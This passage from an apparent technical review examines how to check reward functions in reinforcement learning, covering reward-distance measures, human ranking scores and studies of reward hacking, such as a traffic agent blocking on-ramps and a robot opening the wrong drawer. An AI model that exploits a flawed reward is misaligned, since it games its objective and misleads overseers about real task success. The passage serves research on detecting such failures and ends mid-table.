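The researchers tested the agents on 50 new airline tasks, with four conversations for each:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Original turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Original turn rewards, new advantage formula | Not reported | 56.5% |
| Recalibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

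The original turn rewards left both models worse than before training. Recalibrated rewards left both better than before training, but only 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points ahead of outcome-only training. A difference of 1.5 points is three of the 200 conversations. The larger model became more consistent, passing all four conversations on 53% of tasks instead of 44%. The smaller model's 66.7% was the top of a range that started at 59.1%. A later version reached 68.0%, but it also used a different prompt and a better method for matching tool calls.

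The 14-point gap between outcome-only training and the original turn rewards on the larger model is weaker evidence that badly calibrated rewards do harm than it appears. Li and Shi cite the study as an example of such harm, but the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, was three times as high in the outcome-only run. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap to this difference and another 25% to the original rewards spreading training over turns that had little effect on success. They attribute only 5%, or about 0.7 points, to advantages with the wrong sign, which is the problem that the new formula corrects.

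The estimate is uncertain because no experiment varied the learning rate alone. The comparison is slightly fairer for the smaller model, where the learning rates were 2 and 1.5 millionths and the original turn rewards did 7.3 points worse. But that run lasted 116 steps instead of 60, and the outcome-only agent had also declined significantly after step 70. To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers would have to train with the original and recalibrated rewards using the same learning rate, number of steps and advantage formula, and repeat each run several times.

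### Necessary steps and causes

A step can be necessary for success without correlating with it. If the agent looks up the customer's reservation in every attempt, the lookup cannot distinguish successes from failures, and the correlation is undefined because $s$ is zero. Removing the reward for such a step may do no harm even though the step is necessary, because an agent that stopped looking up reservations would also start to lose the outcome reward.

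To find out whether a step is necessary, the designer needs attempts without it. The designer could disable the lookup tool in a random half of the attempts and compare success rates. A weaker agent that sometimes skips the step would also allow a comparison, though its failures might have other causes. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, base models often got the search tags wrong, so a reward for correct formatting could still distinguish their attempts. A designer would learn little from the same reward if the model always formatted its searches correctly.

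A step can also correlate with success without causing it. In the shopping task, only attempts that complete an order reach the confirmation page, so seeing that page correlates perfectly with success. Rewarding it would not teach the agent how to buy anything, and an agent that found the page's address could collect the reward without ordering. Similarly, the airline agent's errors may cause failures, but an agent that has already misunderstood the request may also make more errors.

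Testing whether a step affects success requires comparing continuations from the same starting point. The designer can return the agent to a recorded state, make it take the step in some continuations and a different step in others, and compare how often it succeeds. If the step raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the designer needs nearly 400 continuations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. These continuations can start from many different states if the designer only wants the step's average effect.

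These comparisons take a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that sampled continuations accounted for 91% of all generated tokens when they supplied the step rewards for a small model throughout training. The model learned more per update than with plain GRPO but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods could generate the same number of tokens. A one-time test would need far fewer continuations than a whole training run, but even that may be impractical for physical robots. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that researchers cannot reset a robot to an arbitrary state. They could still assign the step at random from the start of each attempt, but this would require more attempts.

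### Other policies and early predictions of harm

Agreement between a reward and success on recorded attempts holds only for the policies that made those attempts. On 200 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, *Role-Agent* (2026) found a point-biserial correlation of 0.41 between success and a reward for accurate predictions. In the same simulator, Wang rewarded a different model for predicting well, and success fell to almost zero as the agent learned to stay where prediction was easy. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their rewards and training setups differed. But a designer could not tell from the 0.41 correlation alone that an agent could earn the reward by standing still.

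The recorded attempts don't include any by an agent that has learned to pursue the intermediate reward. A designer could train a copy of the agent briefly on that reward alone, record its attempts and measure the high-progress failure rate again. Attempts from later checkpoints of ordinary training would also help. Changes in these measures need careful interpretation, because *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that even an exact checker can appear to get worse when a better policy produces a different mix of failures.

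Combining recorded attempts with a short training run may give an earlier warning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) models the loss of true reward by the end of training as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ measures how badly a verifier misranks behaviour in a test on sample tasks, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differ. A short pilot run is enough to estimate $u$. The factor $\beta$ was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that overrate behaviour as for those that underrate it. An overrating verifier rewards bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas an underrating one mostly wastes good attempts.

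This formula accounted for 92% of the variation in damage across 13 training setups, but the researchers fitted it to those same setups after training. It also requires a correct ranking to compare the verifier against, which is easier to get in a test environment than for a task such as customer service.

Another early test uses a single batch of attempts to estimate how updating the policy with each reward would change its performance. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found that this test ranked several step rewards in the same order as full training did, but overestimated each reward's benefit by one to two percentage points, about as much as the improvements it was meant to detect. Such a test could help a designer choose which reward to try first, but not decide whether any of them is better than the outcome reward alone.

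## Comparing a written reward with the intended one

Recorded attempts show only how a reward scores behaviour that some agent has already tried. A designer can also work out from the reward function how it would score other behaviour, such as a car crash, and compare that with what the task requires.

### Errors in rewards that people write

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the written reward with the intended one in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. In at least 13, the reward encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. Such rewards can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

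For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward for two imagined drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward.

They then calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive and $p$ is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

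$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Then $p$ is 5/6, so the reward favours driving once the car completes more than five trips in six. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

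One of the nine comes from a racing game, where crashes matter less. Designers may also keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an unskilled agent facing a large penalty would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and repeated. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students. Participants had to train an agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes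 thirsty at random and must then go to the water. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues computed the policy that earns the most reward under each submitted reward function. For 53% of participants, that policy did worse at the real task than the best possible policy in at least one arrangement of the food and water. This happened mainly because participants rated how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step.

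Ninety-seven percent of participants rewarded or penalised something besides hunger, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward for not being hungry. Human-written rewards also fell short in *RDA*'s package-pushing task.

Trial and error can also fit a reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed the real task. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

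Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a rejected reward had to do better with only one of the three, so the low rank correlations are stronger evidence. They imply that a disappointing training run may be due to the algorithm's settings rather than a fault in the reward.

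Checks that need no training avoid this problem, but people usually have to do them by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than the checks by Knox and colleagues. It describes some of those checks as impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### A distance that ignores potentials

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compute the difference between two reward functions without training an agent. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because adding a potential-based reward or multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the numbers but not the best policy. Their measure is called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), and its first step, canonicalisation, removes any potential:

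$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. The three terms in brackets therefore use the average reward for leaving $s'$, the average reward for leaving $s$, and the average reward over all starting states.

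Suppose a designer adds a potential $\Phi$, whose average over all states is $\bar\Phi$. The four terms of the formula then change by

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s')\big) - \big(\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s)\big) - \gamma\big(\gamma\bar\Phi-\bar\Phi\big) = 0$$

The potential makes arriving in a state more rewarding and leaving it less rewarding by corresponding amounts, so subtracting the averages removes it.

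The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Because correlation ignores scale, doubling every reward doesn't change the distance.

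A simplified version of the shopping task has three states: an empty cart, a cart with a mouse in it, and a completed order. The outcome reward gives 1 for moving from the cart with the mouse to the completed order. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses no discounting and counts all nine pairs of states equally, including impossible moves such as going from a completed order back to the cart. The table shows each reward before and after canonicalisation for three of the possible moves.

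| Move | Outcome reward only | With potential-based bonus | With original cart bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mouse | 0 → 0.22 | 0.1 → 0.22 | 0.1 → 0.28 |
| Remove the mouse | 0 → −0.44 | −0.1 → −0.44 | 0 → −0.42 |
| Order the mouse | 1 → 0.56 | 0.9 → 0.56 | 1 → 0.54 |

Under the outcome reward, for example, leaving the cart state earns 1/3 on average, leaving the empty state earns 0, and the overall average is 1/9. The canonicalised value of adding the mouse is therefore $0 + 1/3 - 0 - 1/9 = 0.22$. The potential-based bonus gives the same canonicalised values as the outcome reward for all nine pairs, so its distance from the outcome reward is exactly 0. For the original bonus, the correlation is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05.

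That distance looks small for a bonus that can make endless looping the best policy. The reason is that EPIC compares rewards for single transitions, while an agent can collect a small difference again and again. Gleave and colleagues prove that following the best policy for the wrong reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

of the intended return, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the intended rewards. $K$ is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound for the original cart bonus is over 200, although the agent can lose at most 1. The bound is therefore correct but useless here.

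EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. This is harmless if tasks never end, as Gleave and colleagues assume, but in the shop a positive constant would reward the agent for delaying its order.

Despite these limits, the distance predicted training results in a maze experiment. Agents trained on two learned rewards at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward performed at a near-expert level, while agents trained on two at 0.57 and 0.78 performed poorly. The distances also predicted results in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

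Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with a simpler method that correlates the total rewards of whole attempts. In another task, the simpler method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. This happened because the attempts started in different states, and a potential-based reward shifts each attempt's total by the potential of its starting state. A designer who uses recorded attempts to test a potential-based reward could also wrongly conclude that it isn't equivalent to the intended one.

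### Using knowledge of the environment

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen. This makes the comparison valid for any environment with the same states and actions, but can make it unreliable when one of the rewards is a neural network. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot teleporting across a room. A network trained on real movements was not trained on any such transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary.

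The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), an alternative to EPIC, uses a model of the environment to choose plausible next states. Like EPIC, it removes the effect of potential-based shaping. In a simulation where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, the distance between a well-trained reward network and the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. Agents trained on the network, which had learned to imitate the true reward, did as well as those trained directly on the true reward.

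In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly but gave them similar distances, 0.050 and 0.064, even though one led to an average return of 82 and the other to 33. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD when all transitions from a state earn nearly the same reward, because noise can dominate the comparison. This happens in robotics when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly.

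Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduce a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes potentials and one further difference that doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies. If a payment succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is worth the same on average as a reward of 0.5 for every attempt to pay. STARC treats the two as equal. One way to canonicalise a reward is

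$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is drawn from the states that action $a$ can lead to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average future reward from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random. STARC then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

The guarantee concerns regret, the amount of true performance lost by optimising the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average return under the intended reward, and suppose that the written reward scores policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then loses at most

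$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the chosen distance and environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the worst possible loss to be small. EPIC guarantees neither in this sense. Its own bound depends on the size of individual rewards, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

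The STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Giving the cart bonus only once per attempt still changes how some policies rank, so the distance from the outcome reward is positive even though buying the mouse remains the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

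Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a robot-arm task with continuous movement, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90 instead of 0. A random reward had an estimated distance of 1.38 from the true one, and an opposite reward 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, so they could help a designer choose between them. But the designer could not tell from 0.90 alone that a reward was equivalent to the true one, and the guarantee applies only to the exact distance.

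### When the intended reward is a rare success

These methods are hardest to apply when the intended reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If a designer estimates the averages from recordings that contain no successful order, the intended reward is always 0, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

Even with the right averages, the choice of transitions can hide a fault in the reward. Suppose the designer canonicalises the shopping rewards as in the table but computes the correlation only over adding and removing the mouse. The original bonus then has a distance of 0 from the outcome reward, because two rewards always correlate perfectly when they are compared on only two transitions and both rank the same one higher. A coverage distribution containing only loops would therefore not reveal that the bonus rewards looping.

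Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. It matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random movements and almost 0 on an expert's movements. But an agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards. Mixing random and expert movements raised the distance to 0.40, because the combined policy often got past the wall and then wandered off the expert's route. A designer who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure that any particular mixture will reach that area.

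Missing transitions also distort canonicalisation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 possible transitions between pairs of squares. An agent that can only move to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them, but EPIC's averages also require the others. If the samples of starting and arriving states differ, part of the potential remains after canonicalisation, and equivalent rewards can appear different.

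Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to these gaps. They report that their distance was better at recognising when two inferred rewards came from the same agent, but this does not test how well it predicts a reward's usefulness for training an agent. They also object that STARC's use of $V^\pi$ can require about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider their distances quick to compute, since $V^\pi$ needs only one fixed policy.

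EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward function that represents what the designer intended. Benchmarks usually have one, and the outcome check can serve as one for the shopping agent. None of these distances measures whether an intermediate reward will make learning easier, because the outcome reward is at distance 0 from itself no matter how rarely an agent earns it.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

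Where no reference reward exists, a person may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of several attempts with the ranking given by their total rewards, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b:

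$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the coefficient if all the attempts start in the same state and the potentials cancel in full.

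Take a person who cares only about whether the agent orders the right mouse, and so ranks the three failures equally:

| What the agent does | Person's rank | Original bonus | Bonus given once | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a mouse once and orders it | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Adds a mouse, then stops | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never reaches the cart | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds and removes it twenty times, never orders | 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
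| **Coefficient** | | **0.24** | **0.77** | **1** |

The original bonus correctly ranks the purchase above two failures but wrongly ranks it below the loop. The person rates the attempts in the other three pairs as equal, so the coefficient is $(2-1)/\sqrt{3 \times 6} = 0.24$. The bonus given once scores below 1 only because it ranks some failures above others. It would score 1 if the person also preferred the attempts that had put a mouse in the cart. A reward can thus earn credit for ranking failures usefully, provided that the person can rank them.

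The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, however serious the disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car that earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but a cautious person would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five pairs out of six, giving a coefficient of 0.67, even though they disagree about whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash.

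Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and showed them an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. With only the reward functions and this ranking, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings as well raised it to 95%. They rated the mental effort, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 3.19 without either aid, 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both.

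In this study, however, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, not from a person. The results show that the coefficient helps people choose a reward when the ranking is right, but not that people can supply such a ranking. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 attempts closely tracked scores based on 1,200. A more complex task might need more attempts than a person can comfortably rank, and the attempts have to vary enough to reveal the reward's faults.

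*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate rewards for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway driving. In the paper's method, language models choose what the reward should measure, and a person or model then sets the weights by comparing imagined outcomes. The resulting rewards agreed better with the true reward than rewards a language model wrote directly. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it none.

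For this evaluation, a known reward function ranked 500 attempts in each environment in place of a person. The attempts came from different stages of training on that same true reward, so they may include little of the behaviour that an agent would learn by exploiting a fault in the new reward. The coefficient could therefore be high despite such a fault.

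## Does agreement with success survive training?

A reward can agree with success on every recorded attempt and still steer training away from success, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the reward scores some rare behaviour too highly, the trained policy may produce it far more often than it occurred in the recordings.

### Rewards that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward could never lower the true one. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

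$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms, because leaving out the kitchen then creates ties but never reverses a ranking.

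This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and kitchen, for a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Another cleans the whole house 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, for a true return of 1.8 and a proxy return of 1.2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

The general argument works the same way. Mixing the best and worst policies in some proportion can match any given policy's return. If that proportion differs between the two rewards, a mixture with a proportion in between beats the given policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. In the example, the mixture must use the whole-house policy 2/3 of the time to match the first policy's return under the true reward, but only 1/2 of the time under the proxy, and 60% lies between the two.

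Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return. This remains true when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered. Non-trivial exceptions exist for any finite set of policies, but training a neural network adjusts its probabilities continuously, so the policies it can reach don't form a finite set. Potential-based rewards meet this condition, but the cart bonus doesn't, even when the agent can earn it only once per attempt.

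Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, even if it is small or training is unlikely to reach it, so a hackable reward may never cause trouble in practice.

### Small errors and large losses

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low error on training data does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose 1,000 recorded attempts by the shopping agent contain 400 correct orders, 599 ordinary failures and one attempt that loops. A learned reward correctly gives 1 to each order and 0 to each ordinary failure, but gives 2 to the loop.

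On these recordings, the reward has a mean squared error of 0.004, a correlation with success of 0.99 and an AUROC of 0.998. Yet the policy that earns the most reward loops every time and never orders anything. If the loop were rarer in the recordings, all three measures would improve, but the same policy would still earn the most reward.

### Staying near the recorded behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that depends on how far the policy moves from a base policy, under which the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r > 0$ across states and actions. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

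In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

To derive the guarantee, let $u$ and $v$ be the true and proxy rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $w$ that is uncorrelated with it:

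$$v = r\,u + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;w$$

A new policy can raise $v$ by raising either part. How much it can raise $w$ depends on how far its behaviour differs from the base policy's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $w$ can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares of time that the new and base policies spend taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average true reward therefore satisfies

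$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the shopping example, we can treat each attempt as a single action. A policy that always orders correctly uses behaviour that makes up 40% of the recordings, so $\chi^2$ is only 1.5. The bound guarantees a success rate of at least 92%, and the actual rate is 100%. For a policy that always loops, $\chi^2$ is 999, and the bound does not guarantee a success rate above 0%. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence about the policy that orders correctly but almost none about the one that loops.

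The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the correlation and that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes did. If the base policy never looped, the guarantee would not cover a new policy that loops.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty and tested it in five settings. In all five, the best policies trained without a penalty earned less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from about −2,300 to −57,400, while training with the new penalty raised it to −1,150. Penalizing changes in the policy's actions, as ordinary language-model training does, worked almost as well in the traffic simulation but brought no improvement in the pandemic and insulin-dosing simulations. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only a little but can lead to very different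 glucose levels.

These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a reward that passed the usual test. Success rose during training, but so did wrong-object failures. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A wrong-object failure meant that the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task.

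The researchers took a robot policy learned from demonstrations and trained it further with PPO, using rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. They also trained policies on RoboReward-8B, another learned reward, and on the simulator's measure of how far the correct drawer had opened. The simulator determined the outcome of every test attempt, independently of the learned rewards.

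At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The recipe in the third row ends an attempt once Robometer's estimate exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, this rule would have stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

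Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, and over all eight, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator's measure ($p = 0.0002$). The Robometer policies also succeeded less often than those trained on the simulator's measure, although Robometer gave them higher scores, which is the kind of reversal that makes a pair of rewards hackable.

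However, if the true reward is the success rate alone, no reward hacking occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the success rate rose above its starting level. The damage would count as reward hacking only if the true reward also penalised opening the wrong drawer.

### How a good AUROC hid the problem

On 512 attempts by the initial policy, Robometer's scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object ones.

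Both figures can be true because AUROC averages over pairs. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-object failures and $N$ the other failures. There are $|S||W|$ pairs of a success and a wrong-object failure, and $|S||N|$ pairs of a success and another failure. Adding the correctly ranked pairs and dividing by the total gives

$$A = \frac{|S||W|A_{SW}+|S||N|A_{SN}}{|S|(|W|+|N|)} = \lambda A_{SW} + (1-\lambda)A_{SN}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|}$$

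The initial policy had 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$, the wrong-object share of failures, is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.85$. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76, which could look acceptable.

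Luo and colleagues then used Robometer to rescore stored attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all scores fell to about zero. When it was to open the top drawer, however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one. The scores reflected whether a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the right one.

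### Which outcomes training makes more common

To explain why both outcomes grew, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. Suppose training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An outcome $c$ with original probability $p_0(c)$ therefore ends up with probability

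$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

Under weak optimisation, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The formula then becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. The outcome grows if its average reward is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. Both should therefore grow at the expense of failures that made little progress, even though successes scored slightly higher.

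Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. Applying the exact formula to the 1,000 shopping attempts gives the following:

| $1/\beta$ | Correct orders | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

A designer who stopped at 3 would conclude that the reward works well. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds the same pattern in its analysis of language models. When a proxy is wrong about its highest-scoring responses, performance can look fine while the policy stays near its starting point, then collapse as the policy moves further away.

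This pattern also appeared in a simpler robot setup, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In one run with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

Across 26 settings of this simpler kind, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The researchers set $\beta$ using the reward gain that training had achieved, so they did not forecast the size of the changes in advance. The formula is also only approximate when training adjusts the whole network, because the policy can then learn behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

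### Nine predictions

Using the rule for weak optimisation, a designer can check a candidate reward with only the initial policy. The designer runs this policy on the test tasks, labels each attempt by outcome and scores it with the candidate reward. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than other attempts at the same task, training should make them more common.

The policy determines which attempts compete. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target.

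The table compares the average scores for each experiment. "Near-red" and "blue" are the colours of the decoy.

| Task and reward | Wrong object | Competing attempts | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
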